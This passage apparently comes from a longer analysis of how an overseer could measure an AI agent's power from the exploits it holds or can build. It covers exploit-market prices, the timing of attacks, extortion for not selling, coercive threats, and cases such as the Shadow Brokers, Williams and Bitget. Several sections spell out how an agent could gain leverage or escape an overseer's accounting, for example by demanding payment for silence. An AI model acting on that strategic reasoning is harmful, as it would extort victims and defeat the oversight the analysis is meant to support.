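In a hypothetical example, two agents each have $10,000 in cash and $2,000 of server time. The first also has a Firefox exploit worth $300,000 but cannot find another. The second has no exploit but can build an equivalent one in a week for $5,000. (These costs are illustrative.) M* is $312,000 for the first agent and $12,000 for the second. If Mozilla fixes the flaw and users update, the first agent's M* falls to $12,000 and it can no longer break in. The second agent can build an exploit that week, and if it sells that exploit for $300,000, it can afford to build 60 more.

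Valuing exploits at replacement cost, the cost of finding or building an equivalent exploit, does not solve the problem. An exploit is worth only $5,000 to the skilled agent, since it can build another for that amount. If an overseer valued exploits this way, an agent that became better at finding them would appear to lose power.

Developers and testers already measure this capacity, though not in money. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. A model can meet this standard without holding any exploits. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with the rating.

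The ability of AI systems to find zero-days can grow quickly from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra at finding zero-days in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy tasks, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, so there were still targets that a buyer could not break into by spending money on these models.

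In early 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude was not yet building full exploit chains that escape a browser's sandbox. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by October, Claude had built working chains in controlled tests against Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux, and had extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 phone. An agent that switched to the newer model would gain this ability without adding anything to its stock.

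Although M counts cash, it does not fully cover the capacity, because agents can get different results for the same money. In the AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in for a median of $168 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break in at all. Anyone with $40,000 can buy as much of GPT-5.6 Sol's time as XBOW did, but even with the same model, one agent may know how to direct the search while another wastes its budget. An agent's cash also doesn't reflect searches on computer time that someone else has paid for, which is how the agent in the opening case found its browser flaw.

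The capacity to find exploits is less certain than a stock of them. A search may find nothing, or other people running the same model may get the flaws fixed first. The operator can also end the search by cutting off the agent's computing power or switching on safeguards.

The agent that already has a finished exploit can attack within the hour. If the skilled agent needs a week to find one, an overseer who notices that the search has begun may have several days to stop it.

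## Why the sale price falls below what the knowledge is worth to buyers

If an agent with a finished exploit wants money rather than access, it has to find a buyer, and the price may be far below the most that the buyer would have paid. A low M* is correct when the exploit is cheap because it does little. But an exploit may also be cheap because the seller could not prove that it worked, knew only one customer or had stolen it. In those cases, the low price is not evidence of how much a holder can do with the exploit.

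### Proving that an exploit works

The oldest explanation applies to all information. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. A patent would let the owner reveal the idea and still charge for its use, but nobody can openly enforce such a right over a secret exploit. Arrow suggested that buyers may go by the average value of similar information they have bought before.

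Buyers who price exploits by their average value underpay the sellers of good ones. Suppose that four in ten Firefox exploits from unknown sellers are worth $500,000 to a buyer and the other six do not work. The buyer will pay at most the average value, $200,000, for the next one, so the owner of a working exploit receives at least $300,000 less than it is worth to the buyer. If owners of good exploits refuse to sell at that price, the average quality of the exploits for sale falls, and buyers lower their next offer.

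Miller found that even a vague description can reveal an exploit. If the seller names the program and says that the attack needs no password, a skilled buyer can search the small part of the code that runs before login and may find the flaw without paying. A demonstration is also risky, because a seller who provides the machine could rig it, and a buyer who provides the machine could record the attack. Miller's solution was to meet in person. The buyer installs the software on the seller's hardware, and the seller attacks it over a direct cable, then takes the hardware home. He admitted that this was slow and expensive.

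Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replies to Arrow that buyers can know in advance how relevant a piece of information would be to them, but doubt whether the seller can obtain it and will reliably hand it over. Brokers' price lists suggest that he is right about exploits. Crowdfense can offer $300,000 for a Firefox chain it has never seen, because a customer can specify what the chain must do without knowing how it works. The problem is then mostly distrust, which buyers and sellers can reduce.

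Trial periods are one way for buyers to check that an exploit works. Hacking Team had three days to test the first Flash exploit it bought from Vitaliy Toropov. Tsyrklevich reports that the company offered to fly Toropov to Milan for the tests, but he let it run them without him. Buyers typically paid only after delivery and testing, so sellers had to trust them not to keep the exploit and refuse to pay.

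Testing also exposes misunderstandings. Hacking Team found that an Adobe Reader exploit from the broker Netragard failed on the 64-bit version of Windows 8.1. Netragard replied that its specification had never included that version, and the developer offered to add support for another $30,000.

A good reputation makes such deals easier. Miller had worked for the National Security Agency for five years, and he believed that personal contacts gave his buyer some confidence in the exploit and in his promise not to resell it. Sellers without such contacts can use a broker to reassure buyers. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a 2026 brief on intermediaries that draws on interviews with people in the trade, finds that successful brokers maintain regular relationships with government customers. An AI agent that sold anonymously would have no reputation, so it would probably have to pay a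 broker or accept a lower price.

### Few buyers and little time

A seller with only one serious buyer cannot play bidders off against each other. Let W be the most the buyer would pay, D the value of the seller's next best option, and b the share of the difference that the seller wins in bargaining. The price is then

P = D + b × (W − D)

If the seller has no alternative and bargains badly, the price can be close to zero however useful the exploit is to the buyer.

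Miller's Linux sale shows how poorly a price can measure W. He found the flaw in 2005 but spent a year in a dispute with his former employer over whether it was classified. A friend's company then offered the exploit to several agencies in return for 10 percent of the sale. Miller had set the $80,000 price of the conditional bid himself, and the agency agreed so quickly that he thought he had asked for too little.

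Miller gave the agency the exploit to test on the version of Linux it cared about. Two weeks later the agency had the exploit but still had not decided. Miller grew nervous and published a hash, a digital fingerprint that could prove he had the exploit without revealing it. A few days later he accepted the unconditional $50,000, of which he would have kept $45,000 after the commission.

If D is $10,000 (the other agency's offer) and P is $50,000, Miller's share of the difference between D and W depends on W, the exploit's worth to the agency that bought it. He won 57 percent of the difference if W was $80,000, but only 8 percent if W was $500,000. He wrote that he might have misjudged the fair price by a factor of ten or more.

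Time pressure weakens the seller's position. In early 2007 Miller helped an acquaintance sell an exploit for Microsoft PowerPoint, which he guessed might bring $50,000 from a government or $20,000 from a company. Some offers were as low as $5,000. He had agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company when he learned that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, 24 days after his acquaintance discovered it.

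Netragard's founder, Adriel Desautels, told Miller that sales to high-paying buyers usually took one to two months and sometimes more than four. Suppose a seller could get $100,000 from a second buyer after 60 days. If the exploit's mean life is 6.9 years, that prospect is worth about $98,000 today, but if the mean life is 60 days, it is worth only $37,000. A first buyer who would pay up to $300,000 and splits the difference with the seller would therefore pay about $199,000 in the first case and $168,000 in the second. This assumes the first buyer plans to use the exploit at once and values it equally in both cases.

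Buyers were still hard to find in 2025. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) interviewed about thirty people from the trade and from government for the Atlantic Council's *Crash (exploit) and burn*. She reports that sellers need either an existing government contract or an introduction to the right official. An exploit against a widely used product can take 6 to 18 months to develop. Some firms depend on one or two sales a year and can hardly afford to hold out for a better offer.

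Agencies within one government do not necessarily compete with each other to buy exploits. Some American customers object when a vendor shares an exploit with another agency, and vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that they avoid selling even unrelated products elsewhere for fear of upsetting a customer. Agencies could buy jointly, but they rarely do.

Conditions have improved for some sellers since Miller's attempts. Schneier's *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* describes a market that had matured substantially within a few years. Skilled sellers are also scarce. DeSombre Bernsen's sources estimate that only a few hundred people in the world consistently produce zero-day exploits. Desautels complained to Hacking Team that iPhone developers often had their own customers and charged too much. The finder of a complete phone chain may therefore get a price close to W, while the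 finder of a single browser flaw probably will not.

### Brokers' margins and legal barriers

A former official at the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the going rates might sell a good bug for $100,000. The price could be $750,000 to $1 million by the time the bug reaches the customer.

Brokers' ordinary margins are too small to explain the gap between $100,000 and $750,000. According to the Atlantic Council, people in the trade say that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 percent. Three brokers adding 15 percent each would raise $100,000 to about $152,000, and it would take 15 of them to reach $750,000. Some of the rest may pay for work that makes the product more useful. Some may also go to a broker who knows what customers pay and buys from a researcher who does not, in which case the broker's knowledge only changes who gets the money.

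Resellers, which package spyware with training and support, can take more. One that sold NSO Group's Pegasus to a Polish anti-corruption agency added nearly $1.5 million to the price. In Ghana, NSO charged a reseller $5.5 million and the reseller charged the government $8 million, a markup of 45 percent, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*.

The law is one reason sellers need intermediaries. Many American exploit contracts are classified, and foreigners generally cannot hold the necessary security clearance. DeSombre Bernsen's sources say that foreign researchers' work reaches American agencies anyway, through extra layers of contractors that the government pays for.

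Other rules remove customers altogether. Besides sanctioning Operation Zero, the American government put the Singaporean exploit firm COSEINC on a trade blacklist in 2021. Since 2023 an executive order has restricted federal agencies' use of commercial spyware that poses security risks. Sellers also face lawsuits. WhatsApp sued NSO under an American anti-hacking law, and in 2025 a jury awarded it about $167 million in punitive damages, which a judge later cut to $4 million.

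These barriers do not always lower prices, because a seller may charge more for taking a legal risk. They can also add intermediaries without stopping the trade. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. Hacking Team bought from Netragard through an American company, with Netragard's knowledge, while Netragard claimed to serve only American buyers.

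Some buyers avoid brokers by hiring the researchers who find exploits. Hacking Team suspected that exploit sellers such as VUPEN bought most of what they sold and passed on the cost, so in 2014 it gave the Singaporean researcher Eugene Ching a one-year contract worth about $60,000. He later received a bonus of about $20,000 for delivering a Windows exploit. A broker had wanted $95,000 for an exploit of the same general kind.

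### Flaws a state can get without paying

A Chinese rule lets the state learn of many flaws without buying them. The government issued it in July 2021, and it took effect that September (Mok 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports that vendors must share every vulnerability report with the industry ministry within two days. The rule only encourages individual researchers to report what they find.

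DeSombre Bernsen writes that the rule also covers foreign companies that operate in China, and that officials encourage companies to submit code that demonstrates the flaw. Companies have reason to comply because breaking the rule can bring penalties. In 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to its American maintainers without first telling the Chinese authorities. Regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months.

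The state gets these reports without paying a market price, but they are worth less than finished exploits because someone still has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The vendor is also already preparing a fix, though the fix often takes more than three months.

It is uncertain how often Chinese agencies use these reports in attacks. There is better evidence about an older database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2017, researchers found that the ministry delayed adding flaws to the database when they were useful to its hackers. DeSombre Bernsen also reports that flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, go straight to the police. But the state does not capture everything, since Chinese researchers supplied 27 percent of the vulnerabilities reported to the bounty programmes of Apple, Android and Microsoft from 2017 to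 2023.

American agencies usually have to pay for exploits, and their requirements raise the price. They want tools that work reliably and leave few traces, so they may require extra tests, during which someone else could get the flaw fixed. After the purchase, officials from several agencies decide whether to keep the flaw secret or tell the vendor, unless the buyer gets a waiver. An agency can therefore lose an exploit it has paid for if these officials choose disclosure.

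According to DeSombre Bernsen, Chinese agencies tolerate more risk of detection and hold down the prices of the exploits they buy. They also seem to get more use from each exploit by passing it from elite teams to less skilled ones. In early 2021, before the reporting rule existed, one Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server two days before Microsoft was told of it. Several others began exploiting it before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day.

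So the same flaw could cost an American agency $1 million and a Chinese agency nothing, yet give both access to the same systems. An overseer could similarly underestimate what an AI agent knows if it sorts incoming bug reports for a software company. The agent may know of hundreds of unpatched flaws that nobody has bought or sold, and M* will exclude them all unless the overseer counts what the agent has read.

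### Eight stolen components

Peter Williams sold his employer's exploit components to Operation Zero, and the public record of the sale and the loss is unusually complete. According to the Department of Justice, the thefts began in April 2022. The table compares what Williams received with the most he could have received under his contracts and with the loss he admitted causing.

| Sum | Total | Average for each of eight components | Multiple of what Williams received |
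|---|---|---|---|
| Received by Williams | $1.3 million | $162,500 | 1 |
| Maximum value of the contracts | $4 million | $500,000 | 3.1 |
| Employer's admitted loss | $35 million | $4.4 million | 27 |

Williams received about a third of the maximum in his contracts and under 4 percent of his employer's loss. The contracts provided for an initial payment and further periodic payments for support, so some of the remaining $2.7 million may have been for work he never did. The shortfall therefore does not prove that Operation Zero cheated him.

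The components probably sold for less because they were stolen. Williams had not paid to develop them, so he could profit at almost any price. His employer had intended them only for the American government and selected allies, and he could hardly offer those customers their own supplier's tools. He also could not sue a buyer who failed to pay. The buyer could not be the only holder, because the employer still had the components, and the employer could arrange for vendors to fix the underlying flaws once it discovered the theft.

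The $35 million is the contractor's loss and doesn't measure what the buyer gained. The department gives no breakdown, but a contractor in this position might lose sales and have to replace tools it could no longer trust. It would suffer such losses even if Operation Zero's customers never ran the exploits. A customer that already had equivalent tools would gain very little.

The buyer's gain could also be larger than the loss. Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor whose office handled the case, said the components would have allowed Russia to access millions of devices. Operation Zero could also resell the components, so several customers could benefit from a single theft. An overseer who used this case to value the eight components could enter $1.3 million, $4 million or $35 million in M*, but none of those sums would measure what a holder could do with them.

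### Overpriced and unsold exploits

Sellers can also ask for more than an exploit is worth to any buyer. Tsyrklevich warns that developers have an incentive to state high prices, that brokers offer poor exploits alongside good ones, and that many they offer never sell. Hacking Team complained that VUPEN sent it exploits that worked only on old or unusual software configurations. Netragard listed an attack through Microsoft Paint that required the victim to choose "Save As", and Tsyrklevich calls it useless.

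Hacking Team often refused to pay what sellers asked. It lost interest in a pair of exploits for Adobe Reader and Windows when it learned that they would cost about $200,000 together, though *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists the pair among its completed sales. It also considered a $105,000 exploit that attacked Flash on Windows and escaped the browser's sandbox, but instead bought a Flash exploit from Toropov that cost less than half as much and also worked on Macs. An overseer who took the $105,000 asking price as the value of a Flash exploit would have ignored this cheaper substitute.

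Even a completed sale can overstate how much the buyer wanted a particular exploit. Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that some government customers buy a company's entire catalogue to hide which exploit they are after, though rising prices have probably made this less common. In 2011 the American contractor Endgame offered a package of 25 zero-days for $2.5 million a year, or $100,000 each. A customer who wanted only one would have paid $2.5 million for it and used the other 24 as cover.

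An exploit that nobody buys is hard to include in M*. Its asking price may be too high, but a value of zero can be just as wrong, since customers may have turned it down only because they already had another way in. If every agency that wants access to Firefox already has an exploit for it, the agent may find no buyer at any price but can still use its own exploit to take over the same machines.

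## What an exploit is worth to a holder who does not sell it

An agent that finds no buyer can still attack with its exploit, save it for a better moment, threaten someone with it, or take money for not passing it on. None of these options produces a market price.

A refused offer can set a lower limit on what an exploit is worth to its holder, but no offer sets an upper limit. If the agent turns down $300,000 for its Firefox exploit, it may expect to gain more than that by keeping it. But it may instead distrust the buyer, or its operator may forbid sales, and then the refusal doesn't show that the exploit is worth at least $300,000 to it.

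### Waiting for higher stakes

Each attack risks revealing the exploit, so a holder may do better by saving it for an important target. Waiting is also risky, because someone else may get the flaw fixed first. Axelrod and Iliev model this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014).

Each year the holder learns the current stakes, meaning how much it would gain by attacking now. It knows how often stakes of each size occur, but not when. The exploit's stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now, and its persistence, P, is that chance if the holder leaves it alone. The holder chooses a threshold and attacks whenever the stakes reach it.

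Let a be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a dollar next year. The value of the exploit is then

V = a × (G + wSV) + (1 − a) × wPV

In a year when the holder attacks, it gains G and may still have a working exploit afterwards. In a year when it waits, it gains nothing but is more likely to keep the exploit. Solving for V gives

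V = aG / [1 − wP + aw(P − S)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and the discount factor w is 0.9. A holder who attacks only when the stakes are 3 or more does so in two years out of three and gains 4.5 per attack on average. With this policy, an exploit with a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4 is worth 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77. The same exploit is worth 5.47 if the holder attacks every year and 2.94 if the holder waits for a 6.

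Waiting to use an exploit is more valuable when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as they often do in international affairs. Axelrod and Iliev represent this with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The last column of the table shows the results of the same equation for those stakes.

| How often the holder attacks | Value with stakes of 1 to 6 | Value with stakes of 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
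| Every year | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| Five years in six | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| Four years in six | 5.77 | 19.2 |
| Three years in six | 5.43 | 20.3 |
| Two years in six | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| One year in six | 2.94 | 15.7 |

A thief who sells stolen card numbers faces much the same stakes every year, and so gains most by attacking as early and as often as possible. If those stakes were always 10.5, the average of the six doubling stakes, the exploit would be worth 16.4 to the thief. A government with the same average stakes could get 20.3 by waiting for a crisis. If the thief is the only bidder, the price will be at most 16.4, which understates what the government can do with the exploit.

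The model also implies that exploit prices can fall while the danger of an attack rises. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for flaws, persistence falls, so exploits become cheaper and their holders use them sooner. Suppose that persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that stealth is always half of persistence. With stakes of 1 to 6, the exploit's highest achievable value drops by about a quarter, from 5.77 to 4.27. The best threshold for using it drops from 3 to 1, so the holder attacks at once, whatever the stakes. If AI-assisted searching has cut the mean life of a secret flaw to between 8 and 14 months, persistence is already down to between 0.2 and 0.4, and M* would fall as an attack became more likely.

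Governments seem to ration their best exploits. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, describes FOXACID, a National Security Agency tool that matched exploits to targets. It saved the most valuable exploits for the most important targets and used cheap ones where detection was likely. Smeets adds that a buyer who shares an exploit with unknown other customers has a reason to use it quickly, before one of them exposes it. By that reasoning, the buyer of an exclusive exploit is paying partly for the ability to wait.

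Axelrod and Iliev test the model on Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day exploits, so its persistence was probably low, but it avoided detection for 17 months. The stakes were high for the United States and Israel, and the attackers apparently used the worm as soon as they could, as the model predicts. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the worm delayed Iran's programme by about six months. A government might value that delay at far more than four exploits cost, but exploit prices don't measure that value.

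A commentary from the University of Kent objects that the model requires users to guess probabilities and to measure things that nobody can measure, including the effect of an attack. That is a fair criticism of any single value of V, but some inputs have rough benchmarks. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, which would imply a stealth of about 0.3 over a year if the risk of discovery were constant. An overseer also doesn't need exact numbers to see that the holder of an idle exploit may be waiting to use it.

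### Payment for not selling

A holder can also make money from people who want nobody to have the exploit. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller whose sale would harm people other than the buyer. Its opening example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $900 million, including $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debt.

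Suppose an attacker would pay 2 for an exploit, and a company would lose 10 if the attacker got it. The holder could sell to the attacker for at most 2, but it earns more by threatening to sell unless the company pays, collecting 10, and selling to nobody. Jehiel and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the harm a sale would do to others is greater than the good's value to any buyer. The seller then keeps the good and charges each party the amount it would lose from the sale that would harm it most.

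The holder can collect from a victim even when it sells the exploit. If there is another attacker who would pay 3 but do only 1 of damage, the holder's best plan is to sell to this milder attacker for 3 and charge the company 9 for not choosing the more harmful one. It collects 12 in all, but an overseer who saw only the sale would record 3.

These results depend on assumptions that suit missiles better than exploits. Jehiel and colleagues assume that potential victims cannot "escape to the moon", but a company that uses vulnerable software can sometimes switch it off. If switching it off would cost the company 4, it will pay at most 4 for the holder's silence. The model also has a single item for sale, but a holder who has been paid still knows the flaw and could make the same demand next year. A victim who expects this will offer much less.

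The holder must also be able to commit to selling the exploit if any customer refuses to pay. If a thousand customers would each lose $10,000 from a sale, preventing it is worth $10 million to them as a group, but each would prefer that the others pay. The holder can collect from all of them only if each believes that its own refusal would trigger the sale. That threat is hard to believe, because the holder would give up 999 other payments by carrying it out.

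The parties also don't usually know how much harm a sale would do. In a version of the model where each buyer privately knows how much damage it would cause, the seller has to rely on the average damage across buyers. The seller may then sell to an unusually destructive buyer even though the victims would lose more than the buyer gains.

The victim could escape repeated demands by buying the details of the flaw and having the vendor fix it, much as a vendor buys and fixes flaws through a bug bounty. But the vendor pays the bounty while its users bear most of the damage, so the bounty can be far less than those users would together pay for a fix. Keeping the flaw secret can also be worth money to attackers, as in Guo and colleagues' Chrome example.

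Demanding money for not selling an exploit to criminals would be extortion in most countries, which may be why no public price list includes such payments. An agent that ignored the law, or did not know it, could make this demand as soon as it found the flaw.

### Threats that reveal the flaw

The holder can also threaten an attack of its own. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve, because people give in to avoid future damage and have less reason to comply once it is done. On this view, an exploit could be most useful to its holder if nobody ever runs it.

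Exploits are hard to use as threats. A missile still works after its owner has shown it to the enemy, but a target that learns which flaw an exploit uses can fix the flaw or switch off the affected feature. If the holder keeps the flaw secret, the target may not believe the exploit exists.

This dilemma limits what the target would pay. Let L be the target's loss from an attack, q the probability it puts on the attack happening and succeeding, and c the cost of protecting itself in some other way. The target should pay no more than the smaller of q × L and c. Suppose L is $10 million. If a vague threat makes the target think an attack has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, it would pay up to $200,000. If the holder names the flaw, q may rise to 90 percent, but if the target can then disable the faulty feature for $50,000, it will pay at most $50,000, which is less than it would have paid in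 response to the vague threat.

A holder who names the flaw loses less bargaining power when a fix is slow. If the vendor needs 100 days and running without the feature costs the target $30,000 a day, the wait would cost the target $3 million, and it might pay the holder that much. The holder therefore has the most bargaining power over owners who can neither repair their systems quickly nor do without them. Owners of old industrial equipment may be an example.

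A further problem is that a threat often commits someone to an act they would rather not carry out (Schelling 1956, *An Essay on Bargaining*). A holder that attacks may lose its exploit and face prosecution, so the target may refuse to pay because it doubts the holder will attack. The threat is more believable if the holder would profit from attacking, but the target then has less reason to trust its promise to stop once paid.

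Ransomware gangs avoid much of this difficulty by attacking first. They lock or steal the victim's files and then demand payment. Patching the flaw at that point does not get the files back, so the gangs keep their bargaining power. An overseer who removed the exploit from the agent's account after a patch would therefore also need to check what the agent had taken while the exploit still worked.

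Even a successful threat can use up the power behind it. Axelrod and Iliev describe a similar case from trade. In September 2010 China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's exports of rare-earth materials, abruptly stopped exporting them during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days. Then Japan, the United States and others invested in production outside China so that nobody could threaten them this way again. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to wait for a more important dispute. Publicly using a browser flaw to coerce one company could also make the flaw less useful for later threats, since every other user of the browser would then want the flaw fixed.

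### An auction that failed

The Shadow Brokers auction is the best-known case of valuable exploits that hardly anyone would pay for. In August 2016 a group using that name offered to auction hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. It attracted bids of about two bitcoin, then worth roughly $1,000. Bidders had little reason to trust an anonymous seller, particularly one whose auction rules let it keep the losing bids.

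In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers gave away many of the NSA hacking tools they held, including EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had used for more than five years, according to The Washington Post. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, so EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day. In May the WannaCry worm used it to spread ransomware, and Europol counted 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. The NotPetya attack also used it in June, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

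The auction result gives almost no information about what the tools could do. Valued at $1,000, the whole collection would not have noticeably changed the M* total. By the time of the attacks, EternalBlue's market price was zero because anyone could download it. The damage depended on how many organisations had not installed the patch.

NotPetya would have done some damage even without stolen exploits such as EternalBlue, though probably on a smaller scale. The attackers got into their first victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the program also spread by collecting passwords from infected machines.

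### The Bitget theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bitget lost more money in one night than any broker has ever offered for an exploit. It initially estimated its loss on 24 September at $387.5 million (Greig, 2026, *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform*). Grigera Naón (2026), in *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million*, reports that the attackers used a flaw in the system that processes wallet transactions, so that Bitget's own approval process authorised the fraudulent withdrawals. They did not steal the secret keys that control the funds.

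Bitget said afterwards that it had fixed the vulnerability. If the flaw was in the exchange's own software, as these accounts suggest, it was a zero-day when the attackers used it. The attribution to hackers linked to North Korea comes from the victim's own chief executive, Gracy Chen, who cited internet addresses, patterns of behaviour and traces in the transactions.

The loss was about 55 times Crowdfense's maximum price for an iPhone chain. That price overstates what the market would have paid for this flaw, because Crowdfense's list covers widely used products and has no entry for the internal systems of a single exchange. A finder would have struggled to sell the flaw to an ordinary broker at any price. An agent that knew about the flaw could have had an M* barely above its cash balance and still been able to take hundreds of millions of dollars.

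Bitget, the victim, would have been the most willing to pay for the flaw. After the theft, it offered rewards of up to 5 percent of any funds that others froze or recovered, or up to about $19 million if they recovered everything. It should have been willing to pay at least as much to learn of the flaw a day before the theft, provided it believed the finder. Once Bitget had fixed the flaw, the information was worth almost nothing to it.

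### Weaknesses that nobody sold or published

In December 2026, knowledge of this kind changed the plans of governments and companies without anyone using, selling or describing it. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government, consulted it on what to disclose, and said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They have not named any algorithm, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

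The reaction was large for a finding with no public details. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Others had to plan around knowledge they did not have, which fits Lukes and Haglund's point that people adjust to what they expect of the powerful.

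The announcement also shows that people will sometimes believe a holder who has not revealed the flaw. The government's warnings supported the companies' account, but an anonymous agent would have no such support. The fix is also slow, because organisations must replace the affected cryptography wherever they use it. Someone who wanted to make threats would therefore be in a stronger position than the holder of a browser flaw, which the vendor can patch for most users within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI instead urged everyone to move to standards that the weaknesses do not affect. As organisations switch, there is steadily less that anyone could do with the findings.

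The market reaction is a poor guide to what the findings are worth, because traders were reacting to reassurance and rumour as much as to the findings themselves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain the same afternoon. The statement neither lists the type of mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures as affected nor rules it out.

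A holder could still try to profit by trading. Bitget's token fell almost 7 percent after the theft, and anyone who knew of the flaw beforehand could have bet on that fall without stealing anything or selling the exploit. Such a bet would show up in the agent's accounts only after it had paid off.

### Targets, skill and infrastructure

An exploit is useless to a holder who lacks targets that run the vulnerable software, servers to work from, or a way to use what they steal. The Bitget thieves, for example, had to move the money, and several platforms froze part of it. In Dowding's terms, a holder without these things has an ability but lacks ableness.

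This objection weakens the case for counting future attacks at full value, because an agent that will never have a target worth attacking gains nothing by waiting. But an overseer should be careful about assuming that an agent will go long without such a target. An AI agent with a working exploit and a budget of $10,000 can rent servers in minutes, and a browser flaw gives it millions of potential targets.

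The objection hardly weakens the holder's ability to charge a victim for not selling. The holder needs only a plausible buyer with the skill and infrastructure it lacks, and a victim who fears that buyer. In the small example, the holder could collect 10 without being able to run the exploit. The Shadow Brokers likewise did not need to attack anyone for others to do enormous damage with the tools they released.

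### Other ways in

Attackers often have easier options than a zero-day. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20 percent of cases, by abusing login credentials in 22 percent and by phishing in 16 percent. In cases where the security firm Mandiant identified how attackers got in, they used exploits in 33 percent, stolen credentials in 16 percent and phishing in 14 percent. The exploit figures include n-days, so a smaller share of break-ins needed a zero-day.

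Smeets writes that even mature intelligence agencies mostly use known exploits. TrendAI gives the example of Ivanti remote-access equipment, which had about 33,000 installations worldwide. Ivanti patched a flaw in it on 11 February 2025, and an espionage group began exploiting that flaw in mid-March.

The leverage an exploit adds is the difference between what its holder can do with it and what the holder could do without it. Suppose an agent values access to a network at $1 million. The exploit would succeed 90 percent of the time, so its expected value is $900,000. A phishing campaign would succeed 60 percent of the time and costs $20,000, so its expected value is $580,000 after costs. The exploit therefore adds $320,000. If the agent already has a working password, the exploit may add nothing.

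Buyers also compare an exploit with its substitutes, so good substitutes lower its price as well as its usefulness. This makes the price a better guide to what the exploit is worth to an agent, provided the agent has the same substitutes as the buyers. An agent whose operator blocks it from sending email cannot send phishing emails, so the exploit may be worth much more to it than the price.

Bitget is only a partial exception. Grigera Naón notes that groups linked to North Korea stole a record $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that they increasingly get in by placing workers inside companies or posing as recruiters. If they were behind the Bitget theft, they might have robbed the exchange without this flaw, though perhaps later or for less. It would be wrong to credit the exploit with the whole $387.5 million. WannaCry is a stronger case, because it spread between machines without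 needing a password for each. The cryptographic weaknesses may be the strongest case, since a flaw in widely used mathematics could affect many more systems than a stolen password, which opens one account. That depends on how practical an attack would be, which Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed.

### Damage to victims and gain to the holder

The people behind WannaCry collected about $140,000 in ransom, while their victims lost thousands of times as much. Victims' losses are therefore a poor measure of attackers' profit, and this also applies to the employer's loss in the Williams case.

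Theft is different because the thief gets what the victim loses, though not all of it. Bitget's attackers lost whatever other platforms froze, and converting stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money also costs something.

The damage an exploit could do matters more when the holder threatens a victim or seeks payment for not selling the exploit. A victim decides how much to pay based on its own possible loss, so greater damage lets the holder demand more, even if causing that damage would bring the holder no profit. For example, a company that would lose $10 million from an outage has reason to pay to prevent it. How much the holder gets depends on whether the victim believes the threat, can protect itself for less, and trusts the holder to stop after one payment.

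An agent might also want the damage itself. NotPetya looked like ransomware but gave its victims no workable way to recover their files, and several governments concluded that the Russian military had launched it to disrupt Ukraine. An attacker with that aim could succeed without collecting any ransom. An overseer therefore needs to know what an agent wants before leaving unprofitable damage out of an estimate of the agent's power.

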